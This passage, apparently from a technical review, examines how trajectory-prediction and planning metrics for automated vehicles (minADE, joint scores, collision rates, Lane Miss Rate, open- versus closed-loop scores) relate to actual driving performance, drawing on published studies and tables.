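minFDE does not use the predicted probabilities, and brier-minFDE, which *SHARP* (2026) lists among the standard benchmark scores, hardly depends on the probability assigned to a rare event. The forecast with the correct probabilities, including 0.1 for braking, has an expected brier-minFDE of 0.09. If the model instead gives braking a probability of 0.001, the score rises only to 0.10, but a planner that discards futures with a probability below 1% would never take the braking into account.

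A logarithmic penalty is more sensitive, increasing from 0.33 for the correct probability to 0.69 for the wrong one. But p-minFDE caps that penalty at about 3, which lowers the score for the wrong probability to 0.30, better than the score for the correct one.

Limiting the number of trajectories can also lead a model to omit rare events. If braking has a probability of 0.5%, reserving one of six trajectories for it lowers the expected minFDE by less than 0.14 m. Using that trajectory to cover small variations in ordinary driving may lower the expected minFDE by more.

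### Counting large errors

Counting the forecasts whose error exceeds a limit also gives rare failures more prominence. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, did this with 2.4 s forecasts of pedestrian movement at one junction in Aachen, Germany. They trained a recurrent network with ordinary squared error, then trained it again with 20% more weight on any error above 1 m along either axis.

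| Measure | Ordinary training | Extra weight on large errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE (m) | 0.210 | 0.190 | −9.5% |
| Forecasts with ADE above 1 m | 247 | 161 | −34.8% |
| FDE (m) | 0.550 | 0.503 | −8.5% |
| Forecasts with FDE above 1 m | 7,521 | 6,033 | −19.8% |

The counts changed much more than the averages. A second network also received crossing zones and the time until each pedestrian and nearby vehicle would collide. It reduced the 161 cases to 107 and lowered ADE by another 3%.

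Even the original 247 cases were only 0.4% of the 59,095 test forecasts. The forecasts also overlap heavily, because a new one starts every 0.2 s along the same person's track, so the 86 cases that disappeared could involve only a handful of people. Avineri and colleagues describe the 1 m limit as a practical tolerance, not a boundary between safe and unsafe, and make no claim about crash risk.

Counting the forecasts whose error exceeds a limit does not solve the earlier problems either. A forecast that wrongly predicts a pedestrian will stay on the kerb counts the same as one that wrongly predicts the pedestrian will step into the road. In the rare-braking example, always predicting steady speed exceeds a 1 m limit at 3 s in 10% of cases and always predicting braking exceeds it in 90%, so the count, like FDE, favours the steady-speed forecast.

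### Vehicles that cannot affect the plan

Dataset averages give every scored vehicle equal weight. If a model is wrong by 0.2 m for nine vehicles parked behind the automated car and by 6 m for one about to pull out in front of it, the average error is 0.78 m. A model that is wrong by 1 m for all ten vehicles has a higher average error but would be more useful to most planners.

*Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) describes two prediction errors with different consequences. In one, the predictor wrongly expects parked cars to turn, which does not affect how the automated car drives. In the other, it wrongly expects a stopped truck to pull away, so the automated car starts to change lanes and crashes.

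Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, propose weighting each error by its importance for planning. They write the aims of driving as a cost, which adds up terms such as distance from the lane centre, harsh control and closeness to other road users. An algorithm sets the importance of each term so that recorded human driving comes close to minimising the total. The slope of this cost with respect to another vehicle's predicted position is the sensitivity g. It measures how much the cost changes if that vehicle moves slightly. One version of the weighted score for N vehicles is:

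weighted error = (1/N) Σ [1 + max(0, g_predicted − g_recorded)] × error

Distance alone would not identify the road users who affect the car's plan, because the closest are often pedestrians on the pavement who have no effect on it.

Ivanovic and Pavone illustrate the method with a simulated head-on encounter. Two forecasts of the other vehicle both have an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15. The first, in which the vehicle veers into the automated car's path, has a sensitivity of 0.90, and the second, in which it steers away, has a sensitivity of 0.21. The sensitivity for the true motion is 0.57, so the weights are 1.33 for the first forecast and 1.00 for the second. Ivanovic and Pavone report that the first forecast scores 25% worse, but these weights make it 33% worse.

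The method separates two errors of equal size, but it adds a penalty only for the false alarm. The forecast that steers away keeps a weight of 1, even though it understates how much the other vehicle matters and could leave the automated car unprepared. The lead-car example has the same problem. Predicting too much braking places the lead car closer and will usually raise the sensitivity, while predicting too little lowers it. The weighted score would then rate the more dangerous forecast as better. Using the absolute difference in sensitivity would give the head-on forecasts weights of 1.33 and 1.36, which adds a penalty for both errors but barely distinguishes them.

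Planning-aware weighting is better suited to sorting relevant vehicles from irrelevant ones, but it has drawbacks even there. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021), an earlier version of the proposal, required that the score not depend on any one planner, and so used a learned cost function. The score then depends on the drivers whose data were used to set the weights. In the test on nuScenes, trajectories that minimised the learned cost differed from the human ones by at most 0.63 m and 0.70 m along the two axes, averaged over scenes. Including predictions in the cost reduced these differences only to 0.59 m and 0.66 m, so predictions did little to help the cost function match how people drive. Schmidt, Monninger and colleagues (2023), in *LMR*, argue that planning-based scores have not been widely adopted because they are complex to implement and add a dependence on the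 planner or the cost function.

### Reporting by type of movement

A simpler option is to divide the trajectories into categories and report each category separately. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* does this for three models on Waymo data. The table shows their minADE for vehicles, in metres.

| Vehicle trajectories | Constant velocity | Recurrent network | MotionCNN |
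|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for Waymo's challenge | 3.89 | 2.03 | **1.48** |
| All others | 0.64 | **0.39** | 0.81 |
| Moving, then stopping | 1.44 | **0.58** | 0.86 |
| Stationary, then starting | **0.82** | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| Stationary throughout | **0** | 0.03 | 0.63 |

MotionCNN, which came third in the challenge, is the best model in the first row but the worst in three of the other four, even though it returns six trajectories and the others return one. This is largely because it was trained only on the challenge trajectories, about 7% of the total, in which stationary and starting vehicles each make up roughly 0.1%. The recurrent network was trained on all the data, in which 53% of road users stay still and 18% start moving.

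The row for starting vehicles shows that separating errors by category is not enough to reveal dangerous mistakes. The constant-velocity model has the lowest error, although it never predicts that a stationary vehicle will start, because many of these vehicles remain still for most of the 8 s horizon. The recurrent network has almost the same error, which suggests that it seldom predicts a start either. A planner waiting to pass a parked car needs a prediction of whether the car might pull out, and this row gives no evidence that any of the models can provide one.

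People also have to define the categories, and some may be empty. In the study, no pedestrians or cyclists counted as stationary during the observation period. The threshold for "stationary" was 0.01 m/s, or 1 mm per time step, and measurement noise alone probably exceeds that for someone standing at a kerb. The categories also describe how a road user moved, but not whether it was near the automated car's route.

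Both braking examples above could happen on a straight highway with only two cars, so simple error scores can miss dangerous mistakes even there. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) therefore overstates their adequacy when it suggests that they are often sufficient where road users interact little, as on highways.

### Joint scores for several vehicles

Two cars, A and B, approach a merge, and either could go first. A predictor returns two futures, one in which both cars go and one in which both wait. In the recording, A goes and B waits. minADE takes A's trajectory from the first future and B's from the second, so it is zero for both cars. But neither future is right for both cars, and in the first one they collide.

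A joint score prevents this mixing by averaging over the N vehicles before choosing the best future:

per-vehicle minADE = (1/N) Σ_n min_k ADE(n, k)

joint minADE = min_k (1/N) Σ_n ADE(n, k)

If wrongly predicting whether a vehicle goes or waits produces an ADE of 10 m, the joint minADE is 5 m. A predictor that returned both "A goes, B waits" and "B goes, A waits" would score zero. *SHARP* calls each joint future a "world", and Yao calls the resulting scores minSADE and minSFDE.

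In *Joint Metrics Matter* (2023), Weng, Hoshino and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on pedestrian recordings, with 20 predicted futures per scene. They also retrained two of the models to lower their joint error, and the table includes the result for one, AgentFormer.

| Model | ADE per person (m) | Joint ADE (m) | Predicted pedestrians who collide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | **0.219** | 0.428 | 9.2% |
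| AgentFormer | 0.233 | 0.384 | 6.3% |
| AgentFormer, joint training | 0.245 | **0.357** | **5.4%** |
| S-GAN | 0.528 | 0.589 | 7.1% |

MemoNet had the most accurate individual trajectories, but it predicted more collisions than S-GAN, whose average displacement error was more than twice as high. In the recordings, only 0.5% of pedestrians came close enough to count as colliding.

Weng and colleagues conclude from the higher joint errors that per-person scores are too optimistic, but part of the gap would exist even if nobody interacted. If ten cars each independently match the recording in half of the predicted futures, the chance that all ten match in any one future is 1 in 1,024. Consistent with this, AgentFormer's joint ADE was 7% higher than its per-person ADE in a scene with 1.4 people on average, but 145% higher in one with 26. A good joint score therefore becomes harder to achieve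 as the number of people in a scene grows, even if their movements are unrelated.

### Collision and off-road rates

Azevedo, Achaji and colleagues counted collisions directly in *Improving Consistency in Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Through Preference Optimization*. They measured the share of predicted futures in which any two road users collide, both unweighted and weighted by each future's probability. They trained existing predictors further to rank futures with collisions last. On Argoverse 2, this reduced QCNet's collision rate from 8.6 to 6.3 per thousand futures, and its weighted rate from 2.9 to 1.2. QCNet's joint FDE rose from 1.366 to 1.375 m, so by displacement alone the model would have looked slightly worse.

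Papers define collisions differently. Azevedo and colleagues count one when two road users come within 1 m of each other. If that distance is measured between their centres, this test misses many overlaps, since two cars 1.8 m wide and side by side overlap when their centres are 1.5 m apart. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 between the car's planned path and the recorded paths of others. *CounterScene* (2026) checks whether the vehicles' rectangular outlines overlap, which is more accurate but requires their sizes and headings.

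A model can also achieve a low collision rate by predicting very little movement. When Azevedo and colleagues trained a model directly to minimise a combination of collisions and final error, its trajectories collapsed onto the vehicles' positions. *SAGE* (2026), which predicts a car's path through roadworks, warns that short or displaced paths can score well on its safety measures, so it interprets them alongside displacement error. A collision rate of zero is not ideal for forecasts anyway, because other vehicles do sometimes crash and a planner needs warning of it.

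Collision rates are also unstable in small tests. In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) trained a predictor on increasing amounts of drone data from Munich. Pedestrian ADE fell from 0.34 m with a quarter of the data to 0.25 m with all of it, while the collision score rose from 0.200% to 0.299%. This apparent loss of safety may be chance, because the validation set had only 63 scenarios and the score did not rise steadily. It was 0.338% with half the data and 0.262% with three quarters.

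The off-road rate in *CounterScene* is the share of predicted positions that lie outside the drivable area. It requires an accurate map and misses two kinds of error. A forecast that crosses into the oncoming lane counts as on-road because that lane is drivable. A car whose centre is just inside the kerb also counts as on-road, even though half of it is on the pavement.

### Lane-based miss rate

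Schmidt and colleagues' Lane Miss Rate addresses the first of these mistakes. It assigns the recorded and predicted endpoints to lanes on a map and measures the distance between them along the lanes. It follows each lane only forwards and backwards, so a predicted endpoint in the oncoming lane counts as a miss however close it is to the recorded one. The permitted distance is 0.7 m plus 0.2 s times the vehicle's average speed, or about 2 m at 6.7 m/s.

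The table compares it with the ordinary 2 m miss rate on Argoverse 2, using the best of six trajectories.

| Model | Ordinary miss rate | Lane Miss Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CRAT-Pred | 42.6% | 44.3% |
| HiVT | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| LaneGCN | 25.9% | 29.7% |

For LaneGCN, at least 3.8% of cases were hits under the ordinary rule but misses under the lane rule. Schmidt and colleagues show examples where the forecast was in the wrong lane. Other cases may involve slow vehicles, for which the permitted distance shrinks towards 0.7 m. Applying the same speed-dependent limit to straight-line distance would separate the two effects.

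The new measure left the order of the three models unchanged, so its main use is to identify particular failures. It requires a lane map and reverts to straight-line distance when the recorded vehicle ends outside any lane. Like FDE, it checks only the endpoint. *SAGE* checks more of the path, counting a miss if the sideways error exceeds 1.83 m, half the width of a standard American lane, anywhere within roughly the nearest 30 m. But it measures that error from the recorded path, so if the car was already near a lane marking, the predicted path can cross the marking with a much smaller error and not count as a miss.

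Neither rule distinguishes a forecast that is too far forward along the lane from one that is too far back. In the lead-car example, the recorded average speed is 17 m/s and the permitted distance is 4.1 m. Both forecasts end 4.5 m from the recorded position, so the Lane Miss Rate counts both as misses, including the one that leaves the following car extra room.

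## Whether lower prediction error leads to better driving

The lead-car and merging examples show that a forecast with a low error can mislead a planner, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers have to connect predictors to a planner and measure how well the car drives.

### Eight predictors and two planners

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors in SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded traffic on maps of real places. The predictors ranged from a constant-velocity model to the neural networks HiVT and LaneGCN. Each supplied forecasts to two planners. RVO, the simpler planner, treats every forecast as certain and picks a velocity that avoids a collision. DESPOT searches a tree of possible futures and allows for uncertainty about how other road users will move.

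The researchers first trained the predictors on recordings of the simulated traffic and calculated their ADE on such recordings in the usual way, which they call static ADE. The car then drove 50 scenarios with each predictor, along 50 m routes among randomly placed pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The researchers calculated the dynamic ADE from the forecasts made during these drives. The driving score was the average of safety, efficiency (the car's mean speed) and comfort (the car's jerk), each rescaled from 0 to 1.

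If lower error led to better driving, the correlation between the two would be close to −1. Tran and colleagues report changes in the correlation instead of the correlations themselves, but if −1 counts as a perfect match, their figures imply these values:

| Error measure | Correlation with driving score, RVO | Correlation with driving score, DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Static ADE | 0.00 | +0.65 |
| Dynamic ADE | −0.77 | −0.51 |

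Static ADE was not a useful indicator of driving performance. With the DESPOT planner, driving even tended to be better when the predictor was less accurate, a result the researchers dismiss as having no realistic basis. Dynamic ADE was a better indicator, and they describe its correlation with driving performance as strong under both planners. That is fair for RVO, but the correlation for DESPOT was −0.51, which could easily be due to chance with only eight predictors.

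### The dynamics gap

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch between prediction error and driving performance to a "dynamics gap". The movements of other road users in a recording are fixed, but on the road a forecast changes what the automated car does, and other people respond. If the predictor forecasts that a merging driver will push in, the car slows down and the driver does push in. If it forecasts that the driver will wait, the car keeps going and the driver may have to brake. Different predictors therefore lead to different traffic, and a recording captures only one of the possible outcomes.

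They calculate that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. These percentages are shares of the distance between the static correlation and −1, which is 0.77 out of 1.00 for RVO and 1.16 out of 1.65 for DESPOT. Scoring the best of six trajectories instead of a single one reduced the distance by 0.70 with RVO and 0.45 with DESPOT, and counting only the road users that could affect the car's plan reduced it by 0.17 and 0.20. The shares can add up to more than 100%, since the four factors in the comparison total 1.97 with DESPOT, more than the full distance of 1.65. The dynamics gap is clearly the largest factor for DESPOT, but for RVO it is only slightly larger than the effect of the number of trajectories.

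Dynamic ADE is also calculated from the same drives as the driving score. An unusually hard set of scenarios could make both worse, and so could erratic driving that makes other road users harder to predict. Dynamic ADE has limited use as a substitute for a driving test because calculating it requires running one.

Some later work uses the name "dynamic" ADE for errors measured without interaction. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, replayed 4 hours and 15 minutes of raw sensor data from drives in Tartu, Estonia, through a complete driving system and averaged the errors of forecasts updated every 0.4 s. When each predictor could give only one trajectory, constant velocity had the lowest error, 1.61 m, against 1.75 to 2.59 m for four neural networks. This is a useful test of predictors on imperfect detections,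 but the recorded pedestrians could not respond to the car, so the correlation that Tran and colleagues found does not apply to this version of dynamic ADE.

### Accuracy and computing time

In the experiments above, the simulator waited for slow predictors. Tran and colleagues also ran DESPOT with limited time for each step, first in real time and then with 10 and 30 times as long. The table gives the driving scores for five of the eight predictors.

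| Predictor | Time per forecast (ms) | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | **0.753** | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 | 0.739 | **0.774** | **0.779** |
| Recurrent network | 10 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbour | 224 | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, constant velocity scored 0.753 and HiVT 0.616. A simulation step lasts 30 ms, so a predictor that takes 24 ms leaves DESPOT little time to compare possible futures. Faster hardware would reduce this disadvantage but might not remove the whole difference, since HiVT still scored slightly lower than constant velocity when the planner had 30 times as long.

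The study was also limited to simulated traffic and to speeds of at most 6 m/s. The driving score averages safety with speed and comfort, so a car that passes too close to people can make up for it by driving faster. DESPOT rarely caused a real collision, so the researchers counted a "collision" whenever the car came within 1 m of another road user. The results therefore concern close passes at low speed and provide little evidence about crashes.

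### Perfect forecasts can still lead to collisions

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. They chose 50 scenes of 15 s in which the car and another road user would reach the same point at nearly the same time. One planner used only the most probable trajectory for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepared separate plans for several possible trajectories and delayed choosing between them. The researchers also included a perfect predictor, which returned the other road users' actual future motion.

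| Predictor | Best-of-six minADE (m) | Driving score, single-trajectory planner | Collisions | Driving score, contingency planner | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| AutoBot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Simple kinematic model | 2.23 | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

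Even with perfect forecasts, the single-trajectory planner crashed in six of the 50 scenes. The contingency planner crashed in at most four with any predictor. In this test, a better planner prevented more collisions than perfect predictions did. Comparisons between predictors are less reliable, because a difference of two percentage points is a single scene.

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly higher error, but it led to better driving with the contingency planner. Across all eight predictors in the study, however, the rankings by minADE and by driving score have a correlation of about 0.7 for the contingency planner and 0.2 for the other planner. Among the six learned predictors alone, the contingency planner's correlation falls to about 0.3. Large differences in accuracy seem to affect driving when the planner can use them, but differences of a few centimetres don't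 seem to. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the contingency planner kept driving well until ADE during the simulation exceeded about 1.3 m.

The other road users in these scenes repeated their recorded motion, so they could not react to the car. Accuracy on a fixed dataset was still a weak guide to driving performance, so reactions to the car cannot be the only cause of the mismatch. Forecasts that change too much from one moment to the next may explain part of it. AutoBot's successive forecasts were far less consistent than those of MTR or Wayformer, and its driving with the single-trajectory planner was much worse. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between this kind of consistency and driving performance, but they used different planners.

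### A score that rewards varied forecasts

*Measuring What Matters* starts from the idea that a planner at a busy junction needs to know everything a nearby car might do, while on a quiet road it mainly needs one accurate forecast. Its score therefore combines displacement error with the spread of the predicted trajectories:

score = P × spread − (1 − P) × ADE

P is the probability that the scene is critical, as estimated by a neural network from the recent motion of the car and its neighbours. The network had a precision of 89% on simulated test scenes. To measure spread, the method fits a mixture of normal distributions to the predicted positions at each time step and takes the square root of the determinant of their covariance matrix. This value is proportional to the area the predictions cover.

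The paper illustrates this with two forecasts from the same starting point, one with a spread of 0.056 and the other with 0.346. If both have an ADE of 1 m, they score −0.05 and 0.21 in a critical scene (P = 0.9), and −0.89 and −0.87 in a simple one (P = 0.1). The wider spread therefore improves the score much more in the critical scene.

The researchers tested the score with three learned predictors and one planner on 9,059 scenarios from nuScenes. They judged the driving by collisions, jerk and travel time. The table gives each score's correlation with overall driving performance. The sign of ADE is reversed, so a useful score should correlate positively in every column.

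| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE, sign reversed | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Spread alone | −0.59 | +0.61 | −0.59 |
| Combined score | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.18 |

Only the combined score's correlation has the right sign throughout, but it is weak. A correlation of 0.27 corresponds to about 7% of the variation in driving performance. The correlations also appear to compare scenarios for a single predictor rather than different predictors. If so, they indicate which scenes are likely to go badly, but an engineer choosing a predictor needs to know which one will lead to better driving in the same scenes.

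Speed may also explain why higher ADE went with better driving. Cars travel faster on an open road, so forecasts miss by more metres, while the automated car makes good progress. The correlations fit this account because ADE was linked to efficiency and comfort, but hardly at all to collisions (0.12 or less).

The formula adds an area to a distance, so changing from metres to feet would change the balance between the two. It also rewards spread even when the extra trajectories are implausible, although the researchers suggest limiting the spread to places a car could reach at the legal speed. The weights are based on the assumption that simple errors are enough on quiet roads, but the researchers did not test this separately on highway scenes.

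### The missing evidence on speed, acceleration and jerk

None of these studies relates the speed, acceleration or jerk error of a forecast to collisions or to a planner's performance. Tran and colleagues, Bouzidi and colleagues and *Measuring What Matters* all report the jerk of the car that the planner drives, which is not a substitute for the jerk error of a forecast. A planner that uses only predicted positions and penalises its own harsh movements may drive smoothly even when the forecasts are very jittery. With Bouzidi and colleagues' single-trajectory planner, the car's mean jerk was between 0.18 and 0.24 m/s³ for every predictor, including the perfect one. *VehDyn* shows that models can rank differently on position and on motion, but it has no planner.

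A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could add either jitter or a slow drift to perfect forecasts in a simulator, adjust both to give the same ADE, and see which harms the driving more. Until someone does this, the argument for measuring speed, acceleration and jerk errors rests on reasoning about how planners use forecasts.

### Planning without looking at the road

These measures have a different weakness when researchers apply them to a car's own planned trajectory, because a planner can achieve a low error without sensing its surroundings. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that uses no camera images or laser scans. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. On nuScenes,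 the network's average error over 3 s was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD-Base, an end-to-end model that uses cameras.

| Input to the small network | Average error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past trajectory | 0.97 | 0.49% |
| Also acceleration | 0.49 | 0.30% |
| Also velocity | 0.35 | 0.23% |
| Also the command | 0.29 | 0.19% |

A car's present motion largely determines where it will be over the next 3 s, particularly in nuScenes, where most driving is nearly straight. The command also helps the network, because it is derived from the recording and reveals part of the path the network has to predict. It is "left" or "right" if the car went on to move more than 2 m to that side. Even without the command, the network had a slightly lower error than VAD-Base.

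VAD-Base had the lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The collision test also used a coarse grid of 0.5 m squares, on which about 2% of the recorded trajectories appeared to hit something, although the real car never did. Zhai and colleagues call their own network an impractical toy and conclude that the benchmark cannot separate good planners from bad ones.

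*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reproduced the result and also blames the imbalance in the dataset. Models that do receive images can fall into the same habit. Park and Shim (2026), in *Grounding Driving VLA via Inverse Kinematics*, pasted a picture of a vehicle into the road just ahead of the car, and in their examples three existing models hardly changed their planned paths. They trace this to the training loss. If images matter in only a small share ε of scenes, the loss is

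L = (1 − ε)L₀ + εL₁

where L₀ is the loss in scenes where the images make no difference and L₁ the loss in the others. In the first group, any change in the plan that depends on the image counts as error, so most of the training data push the model towards ignoring its cameras. Park and Shim call this shortcut optimal for the loss, which goes too far. A model that could tell the two kinds of scene apart would have a lower loss still. Their argument does explain why training may never get that far.

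This shortcut works less well in harder tests. On the second version of NAVSIM, a network of this kind scores 64.0, compared with 89.7 for the best existing model in Park and Shim's comparison. *DriveE2E* tested five planners in more varied scenes, and Zhai and colleagues' network had both the highest position error and the worst closed-loop driving. The benchmark in *Changing Environments, Grounded Decisions* (2026) keeps ADE and FDE but also tests whether a plan changes as the human driver's did when driving conditions change.

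### Good open-loop scores and bad driving

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared open-loop and closed-loop evaluation in nuPlan. The open-loop score combines average and final errors in position and heading over 8 s, scaled so that 100 is best. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In one closed-loop version the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion, and in another they react.

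| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives the centreline of the route and the car's own past motion, but no information about other vehicles. It had the best open-loop score of the planners but was among the worst at driving. Its small errors build up as it drives, and in one example it leaves the road. IDM, a formula more than 20 years old for following the car ahead, may choose a different lane from the human driver, which produces a large error but is still good driving.

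Two of the comparisons are especially informative because each tests two versions of nearly the same planner. Reducing IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score in reacting traffic from 77 to 54. PDM-Hybrid takes the plans of PDM-Closed and uses a network to correct only the part beyond 2 s. This doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without affecting the driving, because nuPlan's controller follows only the first 2 s of each plan before the next one arrives. The controller therefore never uses the final point of a plan, which is the only point FDE measures.

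The closed-loop scores also have faults. PDM-Closed simulates 15 possible plans and chooses the best using a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own score, so part of its lead may come from fitting the test. A version of IDM also drives nuPlan's reacting vehicles, and the benchmark's paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), says this may favour IDM as a planner. In Dauner and colleagues' tests, IDM scored about the same in recorded traffic, which suggests that the advantage is small. The replayed human drive, however, fell from 94 to 80 when the other vehicles could react, because they did not move as the real ones had and a replay cannot adjust.

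### Correlations between benchmarks

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collects published results for planners tested in both open and closed loop. For seven planners, it compares average position error with the Bench2Drive driving score and reports a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43). Recalculating the correlation from the paper's own table gives −0.14. Both values are weak, but with seven planners a correlation would have to be at least about 0.79 in magnitude to be statistically significant, so the paper is wrong to say that the result confirms there is no link. Six of the seven planners had errors between 0.73 and 1.01 m. The seventh, TCP, had an error of 1.70 m and the lowest driving score, which again suggests that large differences in error may matter when small ones do not.

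NAVSIM's combined score had a much higher rank correlation with closed-loop scores, 0.90 across eight planners. It is still an open-loop score, since it is calculated from one 4 s plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded motion. But it is based on collisions, staying on the road and progress rather than distance from the human's route. The two correlations are not strictly comparable because only three planners appear in both sets and the closed-loop scoring rules differed.

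Progress was the best single predictor of the driving score (0.83), well ahead of avoiding collisions (0.45), partly because all eight planners avoided collisions in at least 97.8% of cases and partly because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. A higher driving score therefore does not necessarily mean safer driving. SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, yet came fifth of eight in Bench2Drive. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for highway roadworks, the two planners had closed-loop scores only 0.02 apart, although one drove more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions.

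### When human ratings and ADE improve together

In Waymo's end-to-end dataset, people have rated three trajectories for each scene from 0 to 10, so researchers can check whether a model's plans resemble those that people prefer. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) started with a model that proposes 12 trajectories and used a vision-language model to pick the best. It then trained the first model to favour that choice over the other 11, and also to imitate the trajectory that people rated highest. The preference score rose by 11.94% and ADE fell by 10.01%.

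| Training | Preference score | ADE over 5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| Vision-language model's choices only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation and human preferences | 8.01 | **2.67** |
| Imitation and vision-language model's choices | **8.16** | 2.88 |

The headline reduction in ADE uses a value of 3.20 m for the original model, taken from another table in the paper. With the 3.11 m given here, the reduction would be 7.6%.

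This is evidence that ADE and human judgement can agree, but it is weaker than it looks because Xu and colleagues measured ADE against the highest-rated trajectory. Both scores therefore reward closeness to what the raters liked, which imitation trains the model to copy. When they used the vision-language model's choices alone, the preference score improved while ADE became 22% worse. The version with the lowest ADE also did not have the highest preference score. Both measures are open-loop, so they do not test how the car would drive.

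### The case for open-loop scoring

Open-loop errors remain useful partly because closed-loop testing is slow and its scores vary. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, testing one model in the CARLA simulator takes hours, and the driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model. Scores also depend on the test protocol. The planner Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under one Bench2Drive protocol and 73.86 under another. An ADE calculated on a fixed set of recordings with fixed settings is the same every time, and a developer can recalculate it after each change to a model.

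Recordings also contain real camera images and real human decisions, so they avoid the faults of simulated traffic, such as vehicles that all follow the same formula. *WorkIng* could run closed-loop tests only on its simulated roadworks, not on its real highway recordings. Although open-loop scores are biased towards what the recorded driver did, this bias does not come from a simulator.

Error scores are probably most reliable for comparing versions of the same model. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites a Waymo study in which open-loop loss (not necessarily ADE) and closed-loop failures both fell as the models in one family got larger, but this relationship did not hold between different designs. *DriveE2E* argues that open-loop errors are also informative when the scenes are hard and varied enough, as the poor result of Zhai and colleagues' network suggests, but it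 still calls closed-loop tests essential.

Guan and colleagues recommend supporting any claim about a planner with at least one test on real recordings and one simulation in which other vehicles react. The same advice makes sense for predictors, but researchers should also try more than one planner, because the ranking of the predictors can depend on which planner is used.
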